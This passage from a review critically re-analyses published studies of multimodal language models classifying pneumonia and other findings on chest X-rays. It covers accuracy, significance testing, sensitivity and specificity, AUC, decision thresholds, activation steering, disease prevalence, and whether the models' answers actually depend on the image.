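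### Asking for visible features first

Prahallad and Prahallad got a similar result with their plainest prompt, which asked GPT-4o only for a label and a confidence. GPT-4o labeled 258 of 400 films correctly (64.5%), and the three-point difference from Chetla and colleagues' figure is within sampling error. Prahallad and Prahallad used only the test part of the Guangzhou set, while Chetla and colleagues must also have used the training part, because the test part has only 234 normal films.

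Accuracy rose when GPT-4o had to write something about the film before giving the label. Prahallad and Prahallad tested three such prompts. In the first, they asked for a short list of visible features. In the second, they limited the list to 160 characters, added a justification of up to 240 characters, and instructed the model not to reason step by step. In the third, they allowed up to 512 characters of step-by-step reasoning.

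| What GPT-4o had to write | Correct (of 400) | Accuracy | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 258 | 64.5% | 60–69% |
| Features, then label | 296 | 74.0% | 70–78% |
| Features, short reason, then label | 286 | 71.5% | 67–76% |
| Features, step-by-step reasoning, then label | 283 | 70.75% | 66–75% |

These intervals describe each accuracy separately. For the differences between prompts there is a better method, because GPT-4o labelled the same 400 films each time. Films that it got right under both prompts, or wrong under both, carry no information about which prompt is better. McNemar's test uses only the rest:

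z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

Here b is the number of films the model labeled correctly with only the first prompt, and c is the number it labeled correctly with only the second. A z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

GPT-4o labeled 296 films correctly with the feature list and 258 with the bare label, so b − c is 38. Prahallad and Prahallad don't report b and c, but the accuracies limit how large they can be. GPT-4o got 142 films wrong with the bare label and 104 wrong with the feature list, so b is at most 142 and c is at most 104. Both reach those limits if no film was wrong under both prompts, which gives the smallest possible z, 38/√246, or 2.4. The gain from listing features is therefore significant however the mistakes overlapped.

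The advantage of the feature list over the longer prompts is much less certain. It labeled ten more films correctly than the short reason, a difference that is significant only if the two prompts differed in correctness on at most 26 of the 400 films. The short reason beat step-by-step reasoning by three films, which is not significant however much their errors overlapped. Their leads over the bare label, 28 and 25 films respectively, are probably significant because films that are hard under one prompt tend to be hard under another, but the accuracies alone are not enough to confirm this.

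Requests for longer reasoning brought no visible gain over a feature list, but the data do not support Prahallad and Prahallad's stronger conclusion that they slightly reduced accuracy. The two longer prompts also had a reworded general instruction to be objective and to label the films for a dataset, so length was not the only difference. 512 characters is about 80 words, which leaves little room for reasoning. The 74% is probably slightly too high for new films, because it is the best of four results on the same images.

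No sensitivity or specificity was published, so the 74% accuracy could reflect a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 48%, the reverse, or any combination in between. Prahallad and Prahallad mention that the feature list helped GPT-4o identify normal films. If the whole gain of 38 correctly labeled films came from the 200 normal ones, specificity rose by 19 points.

### Five models on bacterial pneumonia

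*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Binary Classification of Pediatric Chest X-Rays* has the broadest comparison on the Guangzhou films. It tests five models from four companies with the same prompt on 500 normal films and 500 films of bacterial pneumonia. Each accuracy below is the mean of the model's published sensitivity and specificity.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
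|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 76% | 80% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 82% | 56% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 25% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 18% | 58.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 50% |

With 1,000 films, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance does not explain the order of most of the models. GPT-4.1 scored more than 20 points higher than GPT-4o, the largest improvement between two OpenAI models in any of these tests. At 80% accuracy, GPT-4.1 still labeled about one in four normal films as pneumonia and missed about one in six pneumonia cases.

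Viral cases often show only faint lines, so leaving them out probably makes the task easier. The 80% is therefore not directly comparable to the 74% that GPT-4o reached on a mix that included viral cases.

GPT-4o's specificity of 18% is 19 percentage points lower than the figure calculated from Chetla and colleagues' letter. The gap is far larger than sampling error would produce on 500 films. The choice of bacterial cases can't explain it either, since both groups took their normal films from the same pool of 1,583 in the Guangzhou set. The remaining possible explanations are the wording of the prompt and changes that OpenAI made to the model without renaming it.

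### Bacterial, viral or normal

Gillette and colleagues set a harder task in May and June 2025. They asked OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 to classify 44 Guangzhou films as bacterial, viral or normal. Each model read each film twice, and was counted as correct only if both answers matched the film's label. Claude scored 45%, Gemini 30%, o3 27% and Grok 23%, an average of 31%. Gillette and colleagues compare this average with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, and conclude that the models performed at chance level.

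That benchmark does not fit the definition, which requires both readings of a film to be right. Someone who guesses afresh each time has a 1/3 chance of getting one reading right and a 1/9 chance, or 11%, of getting both right. Someone who guesses once and repeats the answer would score 33% on average. The models fell between these cases, with their two answers to the same film agreeing 60.2% of the time (46% to 71% across models). If the matching answers had nothing to do with the film, about a third of them would be right, for an expected score of 0.602/3, or 20%.

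The results by type of film are a better test because they account for any preference for one of the three words. The published percentages are consistent with the counts below, where each pair is one model's two readings of one film.

| Label | Films | Pairs of readings | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14 | 56 | 9 (16%) |
| Viral | 13 | 52 | 28 (54%) |
| Bacterial | 17 | 68 | 18 (26%) |
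| All | 44 | 176 | 55 (31%) |

Gillette and colleagues give the figure for normal films as 16% in one place and 18% in another. Only 16% fits the total of 55, which is also the sum of the four models' scores (20, 13, 12 and 10 films).

By the study's scoring rule, the four models together did better than guessing, though they were still wrong or inconsistent on more than two thirds of the pairs. If a model ignored the films, the share of viral films it labelled correctly twice would equal the share of all films it labelled "viral" twice, and the same would hold for the other two labels. The three percentages in the table would then add up to the repeat agreement, about 60%, however strongly the model favoured one label, but they add up to 96%.

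The size of this excess is uncertain. The models had 55 successes, while guessing with the same consistency would give about 35. If all 176 pairs were independent, the difference would be 3.7 standard errors. But the four models read the same 44 films, and if their results were perfectly correlated, the difference would be only 1.9 standard errors.

Gillette and colleagues may also not have applied their rule consistently. They separately report agreement with the human labels, which also averages 31% but has a maximum of 49%, above Claude's 45%. If they had applied the rule consistently, both averages could be 31% only if neither answer was ever right in the roughly 70 pairs where a model gave two different answers, which is unlikely with three possible words. If the 31% is really the share of single readings that were right, the correct benchmark is 33% and "chance level" is accurate. The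 individual readings would show whether this is the case, but the article gives only percentages.

The published confidence interval for the overall average corresponds to 176 pairs. Those for the individual models correspond to 88 readings, but each model's score rests on 44 films, so these intervals are too narrow. With 44 films, the interval for Claude's 45% is about 32–60%, compared with the published 35–55%. Gillette and colleagues found no significant difference between the models (p = 0.093), so Claude's lead may be due to chance.

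The 33% benchmark also determined the study's size. Gillette and colleagues had planned for 122 films, with a rule to stop after about a third if accuracy was within five points of 33% and unlikely to exceed 50%. They stopped at 44. The decision is defensible in that the models had little prospect of reaching 50%, but it left too few films to distinguish weak performance from guessing.

The prompt may explain part of the poor result on normal films. Gillette and colleagues described the patient as a child with suspected pneumonia and asked whether "the pneumonia" was bacterial or viral before offering "normal" as an answer. This wording is not unrealistic, since a doctor who orders an X-ray also suspects something, but they did not test a prompt without it, so its effect is unknown.

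The paper suggests that the models did best on viral films because diffuse patterns in both lungs are easier for them to recognise. A tendency to answer "viral" would produce the same ranking. The paper does not include counts of each wrong answer, which would help to distinguish the two explanations and show how often a model noticed a pneumonia but named the wrong cause.

### Other films and other questions

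Tests outside the Guangzhou set are smaller or less direct, but they give some idea of how much the results depend on the films and the question. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models, which anyone can download and run, on 100 films from CheXpert, using six wordings of the question. Fifty films had a fairly certain pneumonia label and 50 had no finding. The general-purpose model LLaVA did best when asked directly whether the image contained pneumonia, with 64 correct answers out of 100 (95% confidence interval about 55–73%). Gemma 3, also a general-purpose model, answered 56 correctly when it had to choose between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", but gave no usable answer on 84 films when asked directly.

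Changing only the order of the options made a large difference for MedGemma, a version of Gemma with extra medical training. It labelled 56 X-rays correctly when "pneumonia" was option A and 75 when it was option B. These counts and the published F1 scores, 21% and 67%, imply that it recognised 6 of the 50 pneumonias in the first arrangement and 25 in the second, with no false alarms in either. Chetla and colleagues always listed pneumonia as option A, so their results may include an order effect of unknown size and direction.

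LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, was right on exactly 50 films under every wording. The F1 scores show why, because each is the value for a constant answer. It called every film free of pneumonia when it had to choose between two options, and called every film abnormal or pneumonia in response to most of the other questions. [The exception is the question of whether the image was normal, where the same score depends on how one counts the answer.]

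In *Evaluating Large Multimodal Models in COVID-19 Pneumonia Detection*, Chetla, Hage and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 on 20,000 films from COVIDx CXR-4, a public collection. Half of the films were labelled positive for COVID-19 pneumonia. Gemini classified 45% correctly, and with so many films, a score five points below 50% cannot come from guessing. It called fewer of the positive films pneumonia (11%) than the negative ones (21%). One possible reason is that the two groups differ in something besides COVID-19, such as other lung disease among the negatives, but the published summary does not contain enough information to tell. The researchers also rank Gemini below GPT-4 Turbo (54.1%) and GPT-4o (61.2%) "on the same dataset". However, those two figures are identical to the ones in the earlier letter, which come from the Guangzhou children, so the ranking compares results on different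 films and different diseases.

GPT-4o behaved quite differently when it was asked only to describe the image, with no mention of pneumonia. *Limitations in Chest X-Ray Interpretation by Vision-Capable Large Language Models* (2026) tested it this way on 247 films with obvious, typical findings, which two lung specialists picked from the NIH collection. These included 15 films of lobar pneumonia and 30 normal ones. A description counted as fully correct if it named the right diagnosis and location, and as partly correct if it mentioned an abnormality but got the side or the diagnosis wrong.

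| Model | Lobar pneumonia, fully correct (of 15) | Partly correct | Normal films correct (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 10 | 29 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 1 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 7 | 30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 2 | 24 |

When asked for an open description, GPT-4o raised no false alarms on the 30 normal films but missed 7 of 15 plain pneumonias (47%). When it had to choose between two lettered answers for the Guangzhou films, it called 63% of the normal ones pneumonia and missed 15% of the pneumonias. Differences in patients and equipment could also have contributed to the gap, but a good score on a forced choice that mentions pneumonia does not imply a good score on an open description, or the reverse.

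Earlier models did worse on open tasks. Zhou, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating GPT-4V (GPT-4 with Vision) on Detection of Radiologic Findings*, asked the October 2023 version of GPT-4V to list all findings on a film with their diagnostic codes. On average it found 5.8% of the reference findings on NIH films and 16.8% on films from a second collection. Lung opacity was among the findings it detected best. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o Mini* (2024), a small version of GPT-4o chose from 15 options with 5% accuracy. Consolidation, infiltration and lung opacity were separate options, but all three can describe the same pale area, and this overlap explains part of the low accuracy.

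Some newer open models do better than chance on yes-or-no questions, but not by much. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested several on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with pneumonia as one of 13 findings. On the questions that require the image, balanced accuracy was 63.4% for Gemma-4-26B, 61.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 48.9% for Mistral-Small-4-119B, all general-purpose models. These figures pool all 13 findings, and the labels come from radiology reports.

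### How far the tests trail the models

The newest commercial models with a published pneumonia score appear to be from the first half of 2025, such as o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Part of the delay comes from publishing. The lobar pneumonia results for GPT-4o appeared in January 2026, 19 months after the researchers ran the model in June 2024. Prahallad and Prahallad's October 2025 article is also about GPT-4o, which was at least 16 months old by then.

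Kale and Bajwa left pneumonia out of their November 2026 audit. They wanted equal numbers of films for each sex, age group and finding, but ChestX-ray14 had only five pneumonia-positive films of men aged 80 or over. The closest finding they kept was infiltration, which the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected in 40% of 432 positive films.

Researchers have tested later commercial models on chest films, but mostly for other findings or other kinds of error.

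- *CheXpercept* (2026) is a benchmark for the perception of lesions, or abnormal areas. In its first stage, GPT-5.4 was right on 84–85% of the cases with a lesion and 83% of those without. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 93–95% and 81%.
- GPT-5.4 had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.88 for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*.
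- Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs*, used children's films, but looked for air around the lung.
- *HalluCXR* (2026) includes GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and measures how often they report findings that are not there.

Progress on other medical images has been similar. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 10 to 40 percentage points on mammograms. GPT-5's accuracy of 52–64% was still well below the 80% or more of specialised systems.

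A current model would therefore probably beat GPT-4o's 58.5–74% on the Guangzhou films. The results for other findings are weaker evidence of how well it would distinguish pneumonia from collapsed lung or fluid overload.

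## Telling images apart and choosing where to say yes

In the test by Chetla and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's typical error was missing pneumonia, while its successor GPT-4o's was reporting pneumonia that wasn't there. Sensitivity rose from 30% to 85%, and specificity fell from 78% to about 37%. Accuracy rose only from 54% to 61%, so it doesn't show how much the errors changed.

Accuracy depends on both discrimination and the choice of decision threshold. Discrimination, which the AUC measures, is how well a model ranks films with pneumonia above films without it. A badly placed threshold is easy to correct because it can be moved without changing the model. Moving the threshold doesn't fix poor discrimination, since no threshold can separate films that the model scores alike.

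One pair of sensitivity and specificity values allows a rough estimate of discrimination, with an assumption from signal detection theory. Suppose that the model's suspicion follows a bell curve across the pneumonia films and another bell curve of the same width across the normal films. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the curve below it. The AUC is then Φ(d′/√2), where Φ reverses z and turns a point back into a share.

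GPT-4o separated the films better than GPT-4 Turbo, with a d′ of 0.72 compared with 0.25 and AUCs of about 0.69 and 0.57, respectively. But much of the jump in sensitivity came from a lower threshold for calling pneumonia. GPT-4o found 85% of the pneumonias, while GPT-4 Turbo found 30%. With a threshold strict enough to match GPT-4 Turbo's specificity of 78%, GPT-4o would have found about 48%.

The same calculation can change how the models rank. In the five-model comparison on bacterial pneumonia, Grok 2 Vision had an accuracy of 69% and GPT-4o 58.5%, but the estimated AUCs are 0.77 for Grok and 0.84 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o missed only about five of 500 pneumonias, so its estimate is uncertain, but it would still be slightly higher than Grok's with ten misses. Claude 4 Sonnet called every film pneumonia, so its AUC cannot be estimated, because its 50% accuracy is compatible with any level of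 discrimination.

### Three newer models on other chest findings

Measuring discrimination directly requires a graded score for each film. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) obtained these scores by asking the models for their confidence. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and April 2026 on frontal films from CheXpert. Each model made 4,500 evaluations, 1,500 each for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). The study did not test pneumonia. Half of the films in each group had the finding, and half of the patients were women.

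Each model had to answer "present" or "absent" and give a confidence from 0 to 100. Haupt and colleagues converted this into a probability that the finding was present, using confidence/100 for "present" and 1 − confidence/100 for "absent". An "absent" with a confidence of 60 thus becomes 0.40, and one with a confidence of 95 becomes 0.05. If the film scored 0.40 shows oedema and the film scored 0.05 does not, the model has ranked the pair correctly, even though it missed the oedema. The AUC measures how often the model ranks such pairs correctly.

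The accuracies below follow from the published sensitivity and specificity, since the groups were balanced.

| Finding | Model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | GPT-5.4 | 0.859 | 29.3% | 97.7% | 64% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.742 | 64.8% | 73.1% | 69% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.760 | 91.6% | 44.9% | 68% |
| Pulmonary oedema | GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 4.3% | 99.7% | 52% |
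| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.761 | 87.6% | 46.1% | 67% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.745 | 97.3% | 24.1% | 61% |
| Pleural effusion | GPT-5.4 | 0.883 | 42.4% | 97.9% | 70% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.698 | 39.6% | 86.3% | 63% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.770 | 67.3% | 80.4% | 74% |

GPT-5.4 had the best AUC for every finding, but the lowest accuracy of the three for an enlarged heart and for oedema. It answered "present" for only 32 of the 750 films with oedema, and for two films without it. Its AUC for oedema still reached 0.836 because its stated confidence in "absent" tended to be lower when the film showed oedema. A lower cut-off on the converted score would have detected more of these cases.

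Haupt and colleagues did not test other cut-offs, so it is unknown how much sensitivity GPT-5.4 would gain and how many more false alarms it would produce. The choice of cut-offs would also be limited, because the models used only a few distinct confidence values. The task was easier than a doctor's, since the study left out patients who also had one of the other two findings.

The threshold also varied by finding within a single model. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 88% of oedemas but only 40% of effusions, so we cannot safely infer from this study that GPT-5.4 would also miss most pneumonias. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures for oedema are close to its 97% and 25% for bacterial pneumonia in the Guangzhou films, but a match on one finding is weak evidence that results for other findings carry over to pneumonia.

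Differences between the sexes were mostly small. For an enlarged heart and oedema, all three models had a higher AUC in men, by 0.007 to 0.045, but every confidence interval included zero. For effusion, the AUC was higher in women, by 0.002 to 0.022. The clearest differences were in false alarms: Gemini wrongly reported an enlarged heart in 59.5% of women and 50.7% of men without one, and Claude wrongly reported oedema in 57.6% of women and 50.1% of men without it. The study made 27 comparisons of AUC, sensitivity and specificity without correcting for their number, so one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. If the differences are real, using the same cut-off for both sexes gives women more false alarms than men.

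### Moving the threshold on the Guangzhou films

In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) moved the threshold for pneumonia itself. They used three small models with medical or chest X-ray training (MedGemma-4B, NV-Reason-CXR-3B and CheXOne-3B) on the 624 test films of the Guangzhou set. These models are specialized, but they answer by predicting the next word, as general-purpose models do.

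Instead of reading the answer, Farina and colleagues read the scores that the model assigned to the words "Yes" and "No" before choosing one. If s is the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No", the probability of "Yes" when only these two words are allowed is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Picking the more likely word is the same as using a threshold of p = 0.5, or s = 0. Anyone who has the scores can choose a different threshold.

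Their main measure was F1, which combines true positives, false positives and false negatives as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). The formula leaves out correctly recognised normal films, so a model that recognises none of them can still have a fairly high F1. A program that always answers "yes" on the 390 pneumonia and 234 normal films scores 780/(780 + 234) = 0.769. If a share q of the films has pneumonia, constant "yes" scores 2q/(1 + q), which is 0.667 for a balanced test and 0.18 when one film in ten is positive. GPT-4o's F1 of 0.685 on Chetla and colleagues' balanced test is therefore only 0.018 higher than the score for constant "yes".

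At the default threshold, MedGemma had an F1 of 0.576, well below the score for answering "yes" for every film. An F1 this low on these films means it missed between 35% and 60% of the pneumonias, depending on the number of false alarms. Farina and colleagues then chose a new threshold using 100 separate films from the training set. F1 on the test films rose to 0.891 with the same model, question and ranking of the films, so the original scores already contained the information needed for the better result.

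At its own chosen threshold, NV-Reason had an F1 of 0.7692, the same to four decimals as always answering "yes". The threshold with the best F1 on the 100 films was probably low enough to turn nearly every answer into "yes". A reader who saw only "F1 of 0.77" might mistake this for moderate skill.

Choosing a threshold in this way requires labelled films. The ranking is still zero-shot, but the yes-or-no answers no longer are, strictly speaking.

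### Why a push towards "yes" can pass for better diagnosis

The study's main purpose was to test activation steering, a way of changing a model's behaviour without retraining it. Each layer of a model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Farina and colleagues recorded the activations for 30 statements that pneumonia was present and 30 that it was absent, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, called a steering vector. They then added a multiple of this vector to one layer's activations while the model processed each new X-ray.

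For comparison, they built a vector from 30 affirmative and 30 negative answer phrasings unrelated to pneumonia. They built another from 30 pneumonia and 30 normal films, all shown with identical text. The results for MedGemma were as follows.

| Vector added | F1 at the default threshold | F1 at a chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 | 0.891 |
| Pneumonia statements | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| Affirmative answers | 0.873 | 0.887 |
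| Pneumonia films | 0.859 | 0.899 |

At the default threshold, the vector that only encouraged "yes" did as well as the two meant to represent pneumonia. In the formula above, if a vector adds the same amount b to s for every film, the model answers "yes" when s + b > 0, or s > −b. This lowers the threshold without changing how the films rank. MedGemma's default threshold was too strict for these films, so any push towards "yes" improved F1. Once each version had its own threshold, no steered version differed reliably from the unsteered model.

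The amount that real steering adds varies from film to film, because later layers transform the vector further. Even a vector with no meaning can shift the answers. Farina and colleagues also added 20 random vectors of the same size, and several of the chosen vectors did no better than these at the default threshold.

NV-Reason was the exception. At chosen thresholds, its F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.862 with the pneumonia statements and to 0.873 with the pneumonia films, and the confidence intervals for both gains excluded zero. The affirmative vector raised it only to 0.798. Part of the gain probably came from fixing the answer format. The test compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, and without steering NV-Reason was very unlikely to produce either. Steering made both far more likely, which a different prompt might also have done.

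### Newer models and harder films

*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) is the one exception to the shortage of pneumonia scores for recent models. It tests four models that return a probability for each possible answer in one step, without writing text. On a version of the Guangzhou test films, their AUCs were between 0.93 and 0.96, with 0.95 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions.

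The best accuracy among the four was only 79%. Under the bell-curve assumption, a model with an AUC of 0.95 could reach about 88% with a well-placed threshold. Poor threshold placement may therefore now account for most of the gap between these models and a good score on this test.

Changing the prompt can also raise accuracy. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* describes an automated search (2026) that rewrote only MedGemma's prompt, using 100 labelled films to select the best version. Yang and colleagues list an accuracy of 84% for the larger MedGemma-27B with a prompt found this way. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the new prompt improved the ranking or moved the threshold.

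Results on films from adult hospitals show the limits of choosing a better threshold. In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from MedGemma and Gemma 3. When they asked MedGemma-27B whether CheXpert films had no finding, it answered "no" for every one, so it recognised none of the normal films. Its AUC was still 0.921. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.005 let it recognise 94.5% of the normal films, but it also wrongly cleared 30.4% of the abnormal ones.

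The prompt's instruction to answer "no" whenever the evidence was unclear probably contributed to this extreme result. Wienholt and colleagues could choose a threshold for 13 labels, and the best threshold for each was below 0.5 in 11 cases. It was 0.072 for pleural effusion but 0.899 for tubes and other devices, so a threshold chosen for one finding can't be relied on for another.

MedGemma-27B's AUC for pneumonia was 0.806 on CheXpert, with a wide confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.92, and only 0.622 on MIMIC-CXR, even though its training data included MIMIC-CXR and not CheXpert. The reference labels also differ, since five radiologists labelled the CheXpert test films and the MIMIC-CXR labels come from reports. With an AUC of 0.622, every threshold gives either many missed cases or many false alarms. The general-purpose Gemma-3-27B did worse still, with a mean AUC of about 0.53 over all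 14 labels on both collections, so moving its threshold would only exchange one kind of error for the other.

Erickson and Salehi (2026), in *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, found that two models built from the same weights had opposite thresholds, with one answering "yes" too often and the other too rarely. The questions were about the position of tubes and lines on 500 chest films, and the correct answer was "yes" 13% of the time on average. The general-purpose model Qwen3.8-27B answered "yes" 65% of the time, and Clef, a version of it trained to return probabilities, 2.7% of the time. Their AUCs were fairly close, at 0.766 for Qwen and 0.812 for Clef, but Qwen's accuracy was 46% and Clef's was 87%. However, a program that always answered "no" would also have scored about 87%, and Qwen had the higher balanced accuracy.

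### What an answer means when few patients have pneumonia

A "pneumonia" answer is more likely to be correct in a test with equal numbers of sick and healthy children than in most clinics, where a smaller share of patients have pneumonia. In Chetla and colleagues' test, 57.6% of GPT-4o's "pneumonia" answers were correct. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and that sensitivity and specificity stay at 85% and 37.4%. GPT-4o would flag 85 of the 100 patients with pneumonia and about 563 of the 900 without it (62.6%), so 85 of the 648 flagged patients (13%) would have the disease.

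The table gives the same calculation for three OpenAI models. GPT-4.1's figures come from the probably easier test with bacterial pneumonia only.

| Model | Flagged, of 1,000 | Pneumonias among them | Risk after "pneumonia" | Risk after "no pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 228 | 30 | 13% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 648 | 85 | 13% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 300 | 84 | 28% | 2.3% |

A "pneumonia" answer from GPT-4o would raise a patient's estimated risk of pneumonia only from 10% to 13%. A negative answer is more informative, lowering the estimate from 10% to 4.3%. Of the roughly 352 patients who would get a negative answer, 15 would have pneumonia. The other 95.7% would not, compared with 90% of all patients. GPT-4 Turbo's positive answers are about as informative as GPT-4o's, but its negative answers leave the estimated risk almost unchanged.

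Whether such a shift matters depends on what the doctor would do. Let m be the harm of failing to act when a patient has pneumonia and h the harm of acting when the patient does not. Acting is the better choice if the risk p satisfies p·m > (1 − p)·h, that is, if

p > h/(h + m)

For a patient with a 10% prior risk of pneumonia, the risk is 13% after a positive answer from GPT-4o and 4.3% after a negative one. The answer could change the doctor's decision only if the risk threshold for treatment lies between those figures. If a missed pneumonia is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the threshold is 10%, which is within that range. If it is 30 times as bad, the threshold falls to 3.2% and the doctor should treat even after a negative answer. If it is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20% and even a positive answer is not enough to justify treatment. For GPT-4.1, the range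 is 2.3% to 28%.

These figures are probably too favourable, because they depend on the 900 patients without pneumonia having films as free of abnormalities as the normal ones in Guangzhou.

### Whether a user can set the threshold

Someone who uploads an X-ray to a chat interface sees the words of the answer but not the probabilities behind them. Programmers can sometimes see both. According to Erickson and Salehi, people who run an open model on their own computers can read the probabilities, while many companies that host models restrict them. Decision models such as GPT-6 Luna Decisions return probabilities, but through a programming interface.

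A chat user can ask the model for its confidence and apply a cut-off to it, as Haupt and colleagues' conversion would allow. Stated confidence usually ranks images less accurately than the model's internal probabilities do. For MedGemma-27B on CheXpert, Wienholt and colleagues measured a mean AUC of 0.743 with probabilities the model wrote out and 0.819 with probabilities read from its internal scores.

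Asking the same question many times and counting the "yes" answers would approximate the hidden probability, at least if the interface's output is somewhat random. Wienholt and colleagues consider this impractical, and their result supports them, since at a threshold of 0.005 a borderline film would produce one "yes" in about 200 attempts.

The easiest way to change how often a model answers yes is to reword the question. Adding "answer yes if there is any suspicion of pneumonia" should increase the number of positive answers, but by an unknown amount. Rewording can have large effects even without such an instruction. McLaughlin and colleagues found that MedGemma's correct answers on a set of tumour images ranged from 68 to 91 out of 100 across six versions of one question.

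With all of these methods, the user cannot tell where the threshold has ended up without testing it on labelled films. A hospital could collect these, but it would need many. If one film in ten shows pneumonia, 100 films contain about ten cases, and each missed case lowers the measured sensitivity by about ten percentage points. Wienholt and colleagues could not set a threshold for fractures because none of their 234 validation films from CheXpert showed one. The hospital would also have to repeat the work whenever the company changed the model, since a threshold chosen for GPT-4 Turbo's answers would not have suited GPT-4o's.

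## Whether the answer depends on the lungs in the image

GPT-4o has labelled up to 74% of Guangzhou films correctly, but a correct label doesn't show that the model recognised disease in the lungs. The wording of the question may have revealed the answer, or the film and its label may have been in the training data. The model may also have used a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in one dataset but isn't a sign of the disease. One example is the style of the metal letter that technicians place in the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

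### Answering without an image

The simplest check is to ask the question without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images from 20 subject areas, including chest X-rays, and sent them to models without any images. They used GPT-5 to label an answer a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to 90–100%.

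A fluent description is weak evidence that a model used the X-ray, because GPT-5 wrote a complete report of a normal chest when nobody had sent an image. A failed upload could go unnoticed in a pneumonia test, because the model may return a label anyway. Testers can catch a failed upload by counting the tokens in the prompt. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared prompts with and without an image, the image always added the same number of tokens for a given model, such as 258 for Gemma-4-26B.

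Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six established benchmarks and tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro). They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with images and called the result the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The medical benchmarks tended to have the highest mirage scores.

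The mirage score overstates how much the models work out from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% correctly without images and 65.5% with them. The ratio of the two gives a mirage score of 67%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing leaves 23.9 and 45.5 points, a ratio of 52%. Yes-or-no questions inflate the score even more. A model that scores 70% with images and 50% by guessing without them has a mirage score of 71%, although it gets no information from the text.

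Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. By their own counts, this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, it answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of almost 37 points.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. On a held-out test set, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

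A model that was never given an X-ray can only have used patterns in the questions and answer options. The comparison favoured it, however, because unlike the radiologists, it had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind. The result shows that a model can get a high score on ReXVQA without images, but not that the larger models got their scores that way.

Benchmark designers often look for such weak questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. According to Asadi and colleagues, this method misses many of them. On all three benchmarks they checked, GPT-5.1 scored lower when told that there was no image than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. They suggest that the model works in a different mode when it assumes an image is present, but they infer this from the scores and did not examine the model's internals.

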